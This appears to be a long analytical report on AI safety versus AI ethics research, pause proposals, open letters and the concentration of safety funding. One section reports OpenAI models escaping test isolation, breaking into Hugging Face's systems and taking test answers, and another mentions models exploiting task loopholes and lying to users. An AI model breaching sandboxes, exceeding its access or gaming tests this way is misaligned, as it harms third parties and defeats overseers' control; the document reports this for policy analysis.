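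In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone.

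Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. If existential headlines distract people from immediate harms, those who read them should rate these harms lower than the control group does. The table shows the effect of the existential headlines in points on each scale. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

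| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. If anything, the first study found that reading about extinction made people slightly more worried about immediate harms. In the third study, participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

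These are good experiments on a narrow question. Participants read five headlines once, whereas critics worry about the effects of years of coverage. The experiments also don't test how editors choose stories, and editors may drop a story about a biased welfare system to make room for one about human extinction.

Even campaigners for AI safety may have reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that people become more concerned when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health.

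### Attention is not a budget

None of this shows what happens to research money. Participants in these experiments could give every risk the highest score, but a funder with $10 million cannot pay for two programmes that cost $10 million each. Research budgets also depend on a fairly small number of donors, officials and managers, whose choices may not follow public opinion.

Whether a safety grant takes money from work on present harms depends on what the funder would otherwise have done with it. A donor who compares causes might have spent the money on pandemics, in which case the grant takes nothing from research on algorithmic bias. But a government institute with a fixed budget for AI risks can't assign the same researcher's time to both bioweapons and discrimination. Some safety money has also gone to nearer problems. The Future of Life Institute's first grants, for example, paid for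 work on autonomous weapons and the economy.

Evidence on grants is thin. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe a struggle over scarce attention and funding, but leave open the question of different funders' influence. Publications are easier to count, and Silva and Oduro used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by title and abstract. They defined safety narrowly, as work on highly capable systems, and ethics as research on the harms AI does to people and groups.

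| Papers accepted | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Ethics papers focused on race | 17 | 69 |
| Papers naming Black or African-diaspora communities | 7 | 24 |

Safety research overtook ethics research, but the number of ethics papers still almost quadrupled while the total number of papers nearly tripled. Together the two fields grew from about 5% of papers to 12%, so most of the share that safety research gained came from other subjects. This is evidence that safety research did not simply displace ethics research, but it is not proof, because ethics research might have grown faster without the boom in safety. At the seven conferences on machine learning and language processing, ethics fell to 4.2% of papers in 2025, which gives the critics some support.

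The critics have a better case when they say that safety research has paid little attention to the people AI harms. Silva and Oduro found that only 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that part of the gap exists because their definitions classified most work on social bias as ethics.

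Catastrophic risk was almost as rare a topic in these papers. Control, deception by AI, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risks accounted for only 28 safety papers, or 1.3%. Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers were about interpretability, attacking models to find their weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. Counting only conference papers probably understates the work on catastrophic risk, since safety researchers often publish preprints and blog posts instead.

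Company policies show a similar priority. Frontier AI companies publish frameworks that list the capabilities that would make them add safeguards. Most cover weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of control, but according to Silva and Oduro, all except Nvidia's and Cohere's lack such a trigger for discrimination, however widespread. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI (2026)* found that "safety" had largely replaced "ethics" in OpenAI's material for wider audiences, while "ethics" appeared most in its academic and collaborative work. This change in wording at one company doesn't show that funding also shifted.

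### Two fields that mostly ignore each other

AI ethics and AI safety researchers rarely engage with one another's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, and found that 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field. Most references in the remaining papers were made in passing.

They also used a language model, with human checks, to sort papers by how they dealt with the other field. More than 95% did not engage with it in depth. Of the 163 that did, 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 tried to combine them and 32 attacked the other field's approach. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to do so. The dispute is prominent in open letters and editorials but hardly appears in the research literature.

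Roytburg and Miller studied collaborations in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, and that 5% of papers supplied more than 85% of the links between the two fields. The split may be less complete than these figures suggest, because 51% of authors with at least two papers had published work that matched keywords from both fields. The choice of keywords may partly explain this overlap, since terms such as transparency can belong to either field.

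### Attempts to join the agendas

In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued for bridging near-term and long-term concerns about AI. They point out, in a passage Price quotes, that decisions about a technology today can limit people's later choices. For example, a regulator that learns to investigate a biased hiring program will have staff and legal powers that it could use on a more dangerous system. Brauner and Chan likewise argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that fear of catastrophe is no reason to stop talking about present harms. Kasirzadeh has proposed treating algorithmic bias and loss of control as points on one scale of people gradually losing power over decisions that affect them. The fields now share a professional body, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

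Some research serves both AI ethics and AI safety. People refused a loan by an algorithm need to know why, and safety researchers need to know why a model behaves as it does, so both fields develop ways of explaining AI decisions. Both also study how to learn people's values, audit systems and prevent malicious use. Researchers in both fields have found that tests often fail to measure what they are meant to. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks lack a definition of what they measure, and safety researchers have found that a tool for detecting whether a model believes a statement may only be detecting the word "not".

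Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose five areas for joint work:

- what a test of an AI system can and cannot prove;
- how safeguards interfere with one another, and whom this harms;
- how to release models openly without ignoring either misuse or the concentration of power;
- how many AI systems can fail together even if each is safe alone;
- how to give the public some oversight of the race between developers.

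So far, papers that combine the fields have mostly been about values and governance. None of the 59 dealt with making models robust against attack, which about a fifth of the papers in the disengaged majority addressed.

### Where the agendas still conflict

Some safeguards help with one problem but worsen another. For example, researchers found that some of the training methods and filters developers use to reduce toxic language treat speakers of African American English unfairly. Privacy and security can also conflict. Mathematicians have proved that making a system's learning both private and resistant to manipulation is harder than achieving either alone.

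Safety and ethics researchers disagree about open models because safety researchers mainly study how criminals might misuse them, while ethics researchers also ask who controls AI and who can afford it. Keeping a model closed reduces misuse but leaves more power with its owner.

Safety and ethics researchers also disagree about what would count as a solution. Safety researchers tend to treat alignment as a technical property that they can test, and some engineers object that demands for "justice" are too vague to build into a model. Ethics researchers reply that someone has to choose the values a model follows, and some doubt that people's conflicting values can be combined into a single target. More money for alignment would not settle that disagreement, because a model that reliably follows its developer's wishes may still harm people the developer never consulted.

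## The view that research is not enough and development must slow

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe doubt that more grants for safety research would prevent it. They think AI capabilities are growing faster than safety research can, so researchers lack time more than money. They want governments to slow or stop AI development, or at least be able to.

### Why money might not be enough

Suppose researchers need eight more years to learn how to control very capable AI, and such AI is four years away. More money would let them finish in time only if it doubled the speed of the research, and it might not, because, as Ord noted, some research has to happen in sequence. A four-year delay would give them enough time even at the current speed. But if they need only three more years, no delay is necessary.

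AI that does AI research could widen the gap. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of the leading AI companies, says those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. It warns that capabilities might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. AI could speed up safety research too, but people would still have to check the results. 虎嗅网's *刚刚，来自Anthropic和OpenAI的1100名研究员联合起来向全人类发出了警告。* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, points out that people may need weeks to verify a research result that a model produces in days. A model can also find a new way to attack software in hours, while the companies using that software may need months to repair it.

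Researchers at MIRI argue that safety research is behind because it has not solved problems much easier than aligning a superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that users can still trick leading models into producing output their developers try to prevent, and that models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users. It concludes that developers are not on track to align a superintelligence before they build one. These failures show that current methods are unreliable, but the argument for a slowdown also depends on how quickly the methods are improving, which the failures don't show.

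### How MIRI turned from research to politics

MIRI came to this view after disappointing results from its own research. From 2013 it worked on "agent foundations", the basic theory of how an intelligent system should reason and make decisions, and in 2017 it moved to a new programme with much more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led the institute, wrote that the new programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the programme to keep it as their main effort. A year later Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way to escape it through hard work alone.

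MIRI's chief executive wrote in *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* that the institute's hopes of a technical solution had fallen further, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. When most of its researchers answered a poll in autumn 2023 about how soon AGI would arrive, the median answer was nine years, although one person said 52.

The public and politicians were taking the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote an article in TIME calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, and it was the magazine's most-read page for a week. The one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI followed in May. Later that year the leader of the US Senate opened a forum on AI by asking the participants for their probability of doomsday.

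MIRI therefore made policy and communications its main work in 2023. Its first objective was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better. If governments would not agree to that, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, later. It thought these efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of. MIRI does not want a permanent ban on superintelligence, and says that never developing it would be an enormous tragedy for humanity.

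A dissenting note in the same document argued that MIRI was better at research than at politics, and that technical work on safety standards would do more than a public campaign to persuade AI companies and government scientists. One reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would put people off technical research. A member of MIRI's communications team later wrote, in a reply to a post by Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the institute had a new team working on technical governance and did much less alignment research than before.

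MIRI's disappointment is better evidence about its own research programmes than about the whole field. MIRI also thought most other researchers were working on side issues or assuming away the hardest parts of the problem, but that is only its judgement. Specialists in AI risk also tend to prefer policy work to technical work, so MIRI is not alone in its new priorities.

### A draft treaty

In November 2025 Scher and colleagues published a draft of the agreement that MIRI wants. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model. The draft measures this by the total number of arithmetic operations:

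- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the coalition must approve and monitor it.
- Below 10²², anyone may train a model without permission.

The upper limit is below the 4 × 10²⁴ or so operations it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, so nobody could train another model on that scale. People could keep using existing models. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

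The treaty would also ban some research, because better algorithms can make a model more capable without extra computation. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions and lose access to chips, and the coalition would disrupt projects to build superintelligence if necessary.

Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades. They acknowledge that it would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create some opportunities for authoritarian governments. They still prefer it to a 10% chance of extinction, a figure they say many experts accept. They note that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. But the halt would justify these sacrifices only if it worked, and they also say that governments do not yet have the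 political will to adopt it.

### What the open letters ask for

Most public appeals have asked for less than MIRI's treaty. The best-known early one is the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023. The Statement on Superintelligence followed in October 2025, and more than 850 public figures signed it, according to dig.watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development*. Three more appeared in 2026: *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* in March, *Pacing the Frontier* in July, and Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* in the autumn.

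| Text | Request | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause letter (March 2023) | AI laboratories should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments should step in if they refuse | Thousands of people, including Bengio, Russell and Musk |
| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it | Tens of thousands of people, including Hinton and Bengio |
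| Pro-Human AI Declaration (March 2026) | Humans should stay in charge of AI | More than 40 organisations, including trade unions, faith groups and campaign groups |
| Pacing the Frontier (July 2026) | The US government should support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development | 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies |
| Team Human (autumn 2026) | A global slowdown through international agreements | Online video creators and members of the public |

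The 2023 letter first asked companies to pause for six months, and none of the leading ones did. Yudkowsky refused to sign it because he thought it asked for too little. A six-month pause would help only if people used it for something lasting, such as writing regulations, because six months of research would barely advance a problem that takes decades to solve.

The 2025 statement replaced the fixed period with two conditions: broad agreement among scientists and enough public support. This addresses the risk of a pause ending too early, but the statement doesn't say who would decide that scientists broadly agree or how much public support is enough. A ban could therefore last as long as a determined minority of scientists objected.

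The Pro-Human AI Declaration is notable mainly for its supporters, who include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. Groups concerned with harm to children and online hate signed alongside Pause AI and ControlAI, which campaign about the risk from superintelligence. Evidently, people who disagree about whether present harms or future catastrophes matter more can support the same general demand for human control.

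Team Human aims at a much larger audience. Its creators, who include the science channel Kurzgesagt and the engineer Mark Rober, have more than 300 million subscribers between them. The Center for AI Safety promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

### The Hugging Face incident and the July statement

In July 2026, about a week before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model. It had turned off some safeguards for the test and tried to isolate the models from the internet. The models got out anyway and took the test answers from Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI concluded that the models had concentrated on a narrow goal and gone to extremes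 to reach it. The company tightened its controls and said this would slow some of its research.

The models pursued their assigned goal by a method their operators had not intended, a danger Wiener had warned about in 1960. They did not need any wish to escape or to harm people to do this. It happened during a test, before OpenAI had released the stronger model, so rules that apply only to the release of models would not have prevented it. This is a reason to want some control over development as well, even if one could treat the incident as an ordinary security failure that better isolation would fix.

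*Pacing the Frontier* says that industry, governments and society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing development alone. It asks the US government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The statement asks for the ability to slow development but does not ask anyone to slow down now. Some news reports missed this difference. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) said the signatories had urged the government to slow development, and Euronews' *The people building AI are asking governments to 'decelerate' the industry* (2026) made a similar claim in its headline. Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) more accurately described a request for tools to slow AI "if needed".

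The signatories include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. Signatories' personal comments show that they want different things. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wrote of a "possible need" for coordination and wanted companies to start designing it voluntarily. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" in order to survive. Both could sign because the request is close to MIRI's off switch, which is useful to people whether they want to use it now or hope never to.

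People who call for a slowdown are also calling for some research, because somebody has to work out how one country could verify that another had slowed down. That work has to be paid for, so they still compete for safety funding, even if they would spend it differently.

### The mathematicians' appeal

On 16 September 2026, 42 mathematicians from outside the AI companies, all fellows or foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president, Paul Nurse. They expressed "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI", according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026). Коваленко's *МАТЕМАТИКИ ГОВОРЯТЬ ПРО НАДЗВИЧАЙНУ ЗАГРОЗУ ВІД ШІ* (2026) explains that they wanted the Society to recognise an emergency publicly and use its authority to persuade the government and the media.

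In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, the Oxford mathematician Ben Green (2026) replied to people who suspect that warnings about AI are hype or an attempt by AI companies to protect their interests. He argued that mathematicians, who had just watched AI overtake much of their own work, could see the speed of progress for themselves without relying on company publicity. The letter said that in three months the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic had gone from about the level of a strong student to solving several open research questions.

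The signatories took care to be independent. *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* says none of them had "any significant involvement with AI companies". Terence Tao, who published Green's post on his blog, supported the letter but could not sign it because he had worked with the industry.

This makes the letter good evidence that AI progress is real and fast. It is weaker evidence of an existential danger, because nobody can judge from skill in mathematics whether an AI system will resist control or how long alignment research will take. Luckhurst (2026) reports in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* that the letter came after AI executives had put the chance of human extinction in the next decade at 10%. The mathematicians' concern about the size of the danger may therefore not be fully independent of the companies.

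Another 500 mathematicians later endorsed the letter. On 29 October the Royal Society hosted a conference on mathematics in the age of AI, organised by Green and Jon Keating. About 300 people filled the building and 700 more followed online. Luckhurst doubted that a conference was the response the signatories had wanted.

### Enforcement and foreign rivals

Many people object that nobody could enforce a pause. Scher and colleagues reply that training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. Governments could track new chips from the factory and find existing ones through sales records, power consumption, inspections and informants. Inspectors would need constant physical access to the chips until engineers could build reliable monitoring into them.

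Research is much harder to police than chips. A better algorithm may fit in a notebook, and the treaty would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to find people working on one. The limits on computation can't make up for this, because models trained at the legal maximum will become more capable as methods improve. Scher and colleagues concede that such advances could undermine their plan. An agreement to limit the largest training runs for a few years therefore looks much easier to enforce than a halt lasting decades. Delaying an agreement also makes it harder to enforce, since there will be more chips, spread among more owners.

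Others fear that a pause would help China. Moriarty (2026) reports in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* that David Sacks, the White House's former adviser on AI, said in June 2026 that the American lead was only six to nine months and warned that too much regulation could end it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before another country caught up.

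Sacks uses America's short lead over China to argue against regulation, while Scher and colleagues use it to argue for a treaty. The short lead is a strong objection to a pause by America alone, but a much weaker one to a joint pause, which would restrain China too. If China might cheat, the objection regains force, so its strength depends on how well each country could check the other's compliance. *Pacing the Frontier* calls for research on such checks before anyone has to rely on them.

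### Who would gain from a slowdown

Critics also suspect that large AI companies want rules that would keep competitors out, since the richest companies can most easily afford licences and mandatory tests. 虎嗅网 accepts that regulation could both reduce the danger and protect the market leaders. But it notes that individual employees of several rival companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and that the companies did not formally organise it. The mathematicians' letter is even harder to explain as a commercial strategy.

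In September 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slower pace, Sacks told them to go ahead but to expect nothing from the government in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks wanted product liability, under which companies pay for the damage they cause, instead of having officials approve models. This would remove one way for companies to profit from a slowdown. But it would do little about the problem described in *Pacing the Frontier*, that each company fears losing to the others if it stops first, and liability can't compensate anyone after human extinction.

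A treaty like MIRI's would stop the leading companies' largest training runs, but it could also protect those companies. If existing models remained in use and nobody could train a better one, the company with the best model would face no new competitor. Governments would have to deal with this separately, for example by regulating prices or access.

### Whether safety research needs stronger models

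A different objection is that a pause would also hold back safety research. If LeCun's comparison with jet engines is right, researchers who are not allowed to build more capable models will have to guess how those models behave.

Researchers could spend years studying why existing models make particular choices, which nobody can reliably explain, without needing a stronger model. But Scher and colleagues also expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in much more capable systems, and they expect failures of those systems to be irrecoverable. This supports the objection to a pause, because researchers couldn't study those problems during one, but it is also a reason to pause, because the problems should not be discovered by accident.

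How much researchers could learn during a pause therefore matters a great deal. Yudkowsky and Soares are so pessimistic that they think people should not attempt to align superintelligence with their present abilities. They would use a pause to make people more intelligent, perhaps by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to these smarter successors. One reader of MIRI's update replied that dangerous AI was probably only a few years away and mind uploading many decades away. Someone who expects both ordinary research and human enhancement to fail has little reason to want a temporary pause, because they would expect it only to postpone the catastrophe.

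A more hopeful person might want a shorter slowdown at a point where AI is useful for safety research but not yet dangerous. That point would be hard to recognise before it passed, which is another reason to have the means of slowing down ready in advance.

### How governments responded

President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026. Two days after Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the industry to slow down, Trump told reporters in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) quotes him as saying that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT". He denied playing down the risk but complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing as Trump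 insists he's not downplaying*, 2026). Later that month, companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on AI safety.

Congress was divided and did not act. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thought neither major legislation nor global cooperation was likely before a serious incident. The European Union chose to discipline AI companies through product liability, with strict rules starting on 9 December 2026.

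Other governments were more receptive to slowing down. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, wrote that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. At the United Nations that week, world leaders called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Speaking for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

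## The view that the money distorts the field

Much of the organised concern about AI risk depends on a few rich donors. Some critics think these donors have frightened the public into opposing a useful industry. Others think the donors share that industry's ideology and have narrowed what researchers study. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 adds a different problem, because much of the money for scrutinising AI companies may soon come from shares in those companies.

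### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, blamed Americans' distrust of the technology on a $1 billion campaign by what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025) explains in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture. Weiss-Blatt had mapped hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. She traced much of their money to a small circle that included Moskovitz, Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin (creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum) and Sam Bankman-Fried (founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX). Open Philanthropy was by far the largest donor. She concluded that the movement had been built from the top down.

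Weiss-Blatt is right that the money is concentrated. Todd pointed out in early 2025 that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, on Open Philanthropy's advice. Many organisations got about 80% of their budgets from Good Ventures.

Sacks also claimed that this money had changed public opinion. He cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The poll's results for other countries, given in Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, don't fit this explanation well. Only 40% of Canadians and 36% of people in the Netherlands thought the benefits were greater, so the donors' spending would have to have affected opinion about as much there as in the United States. A poll taken at one time also can't show whether opinion changed after the donors began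 to spend.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. This reply gets some support from Trippenbach and colleagues, who argue that messages about extinction don't mobilise people for long. The donors probably did more to build organisations and train specialists than to frighten the public.

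Even if donors had created the concern, the danger could still be real. Wiener and Good described it decades before anyone paid for research on it. Sacks also has his own interests, as a venture capitalist who has long opposed regulating the industry. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Fortune that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed "unprecedented risks", and that the funder supported nonpartisan work on both.

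The journalist Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, also suspects the rich of spreading panic, but believes they do it because it makes them richer, whereas Sacks thinks the panic hurts AI companies. Both would need to show how the spending affects the industry, which they can't do with a list of donors.

### What the totals count

In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt published a new map of the funding, with a total of $2.9 billion. The total combines grants already paid, transfers between organisations, and commitments for future years. Including transfers can count the same money twice. If a donor gives $10 million to a grant-making fund, which passes $9 million to a research group, adding the two payments gives $19 million, although the donor gave only $10 million.

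Future commitments are a different problem, since donors may never pay them. The increase from just over $1 billion in Weiss-Blatt's earlier count therefore doesn't mean that spending nearly tripled in a year. The map is more useful for tracing which organisations depend on the same donors, because a transfer between two groups is evidence of a connection even when it adds no new money. The map also leaves out what AI companies spend on promoting and defending their products, so it can't show which side has more influence.

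The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, gives a still larger figure. According to the New York Post, it found that a network around Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and had another $37.8 billion "publicly pledged". *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blog post, calls the newspaper's account deceptive.

The $37.8 billion is exactly what the pledges of Anthropic's seven founders would have been worth at the company's February 2026 valuation. If that is its source, the figure counts money that the founders have not promised to AI safety and may decide not to give at all. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), but that total includes money for global health and animal welfare. The Bull Moose Project's figure of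 $611 million for donations likewise combines gifts to political candidates with grants to safety organisations.

### Whether donors' beliefs narrowed the research

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make the opposite criticism. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they trace the race to build AGI to seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Their initials spell TESCREAL. Most of these movements hope that technology will let people overcome their biological limits, or give great weight to the welfare of a vast future population.

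Gebru and Torres argue that these ideas descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and that wealthy believers have funded both companies trying to build AGI and organisations warning about it. They see the two as parts of one project, because both treat AGI as the most important thing that could happen to humanity. They want engineers to build systems for well-defined tasks instead. Engineers can test whether such a system does its job safely, but nobody can write a complete set of tests for a machine meant to do everything.

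AI developers and safety advocates do overlap socially. In Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, the editor Josh Marshall describes rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists as "ubiquitous" in both groups. But people in these movements disagree about what to do. MIRI wants a treaty to stop the companies' largest training runs, while the companies keep training larger models. Where an idea came from also doesn't settle whether it is true. The point about testing is stronger, and someone could accept it without accepting any of the history.

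In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues examine the field's online forums, careers advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. An epistemic culture is the set of habits by which a group decides what counts as knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues argue that these activities reinforce one another. For example, a student might discover AI risk on a forum, take advice from a careers charity, win a grant from the donor who supports that charity, and publish the results on the same forum. Everyone who judged the student's work could share the same assumptions.

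Many young fields train their own members and publish in their own outlets, so this pattern alone doesn't prove that the field's conclusions are wrong. Whether the field engages with outside criticism matters more. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that most AI safety papers never refer to AI ethics research, which supports Ahmed and colleagues. Yet very few of the conference papers that Silva and Oduro classified as safety research dealt with catastrophic risk, so if the donors wanted academic safety research to be mainly about catastrophe, they have not succeeded.

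Open Philanthropy has been candid that it chooses grants according to its own view of what matters. Luke Muehlhauser, who led its work on AI governance, explained in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) that it concentrated on transformative AI. It had found few policy goals that it was confident would improve the outcome, so it mostly funded research into which goals were worth pursuing, work towards the few it supported, and efforts to build up the field. This was a reasonable way to spend money under uncertainty, but it meant that researchers with a different idea of the problem had to find another donor.

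The range later narrowed in some respects. By early 2025, according to Todd, Good Ventures had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems might be conscious, and organisations linked to the rationalist community, including LessWrong and MIRI. Many think tanks outside the United States also did not take its money because they didn't want to seem influenced by an American funder.

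Coefficient Giving acknowledges the drawback of relying on one donor and has asked for more funders who make independent choices. It estimates that the AI safety grants it recommends to other donors typically do two to five times as much good per dollar as the marginal grants it makes with Good Ventures' money. The difference arises because Good Ventures is poorly placed to make some very good grants. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said in July 2026 that there was plenty of room for other organisations and that he didn't expect his own to be overwhelmingly dominant.

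New grant programmes may not make the money much more independent. *AI safety funder bulletin* describes Lightcone Commons, a programme announced in 2026 that plans four rounds of grants a year. It may bring in grantmakers with different judgement, but its initial funders include Tallinn and Moskovitz, who already fund the field.

### Safety donors who invested in Anthropic

Several AI safety donors were also early investors in the AI company Anthropic. Tallinn led its first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and is an observer on its board. Moskovitz also invested early. According to the EA Forum, the non-profit Macroscopic Ventures gave about $30 million in grants in 2025, partly to reduce existential risks, and invested in Anthropic's first two main funding rounds. FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic in 2022.

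Some connections are older and more personal. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky took a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky lived in the same house as Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later founded Anthropic with five others, and Karnofsky joined it in 2025.

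An investor who fears AI may have good reasons to own part of an AI company. The investment might help a more careful company compete, or give the investor some influence over it, and any profit can pay for safety research. The investment becomes a problem when the same person also funds an organisation that judges the company.

Tallinn is the main funder of SaferAI, which rates how well AI companies manage risk. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* adds that an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and has commented on how it produces its ratings, and that SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy. SaferAI has issued three downgrades, which suggests that it doesn't simply serve its funder's interests. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* objects to the arrangement whatever the ratings are. If an early investor in a drug company paid for the institute that evaluated the company's drug, the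 institute would have to disclose the funding, but no regulator requires such disclosure in AI safety.

Research on the donors can come from people they support. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Schiff and SaferAI founder Siméon Campos, describes "a philanthropic ecosystem at the forefront of AI".

In 2025, Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares to a non-profit so that they would not profit personally. This removes a private motive for protecting the company. But if the non-profit keeps the shares, the amount it can give away still depends on how well Anthropic does.

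### FTX and the money that disappeared

FTX is the clearest case of a donor's business failing. In February 2022 Bankman-Fried's company launched the FTX Future Fund, which aimed to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly up to $1 billion. Its main causes included AI safety and preventing pandemics. By September it had committed about $160 million. Some people left secure jobs to start safety organisations because so much money seemed to be coming.

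In November customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not repay them. The fund's whole staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

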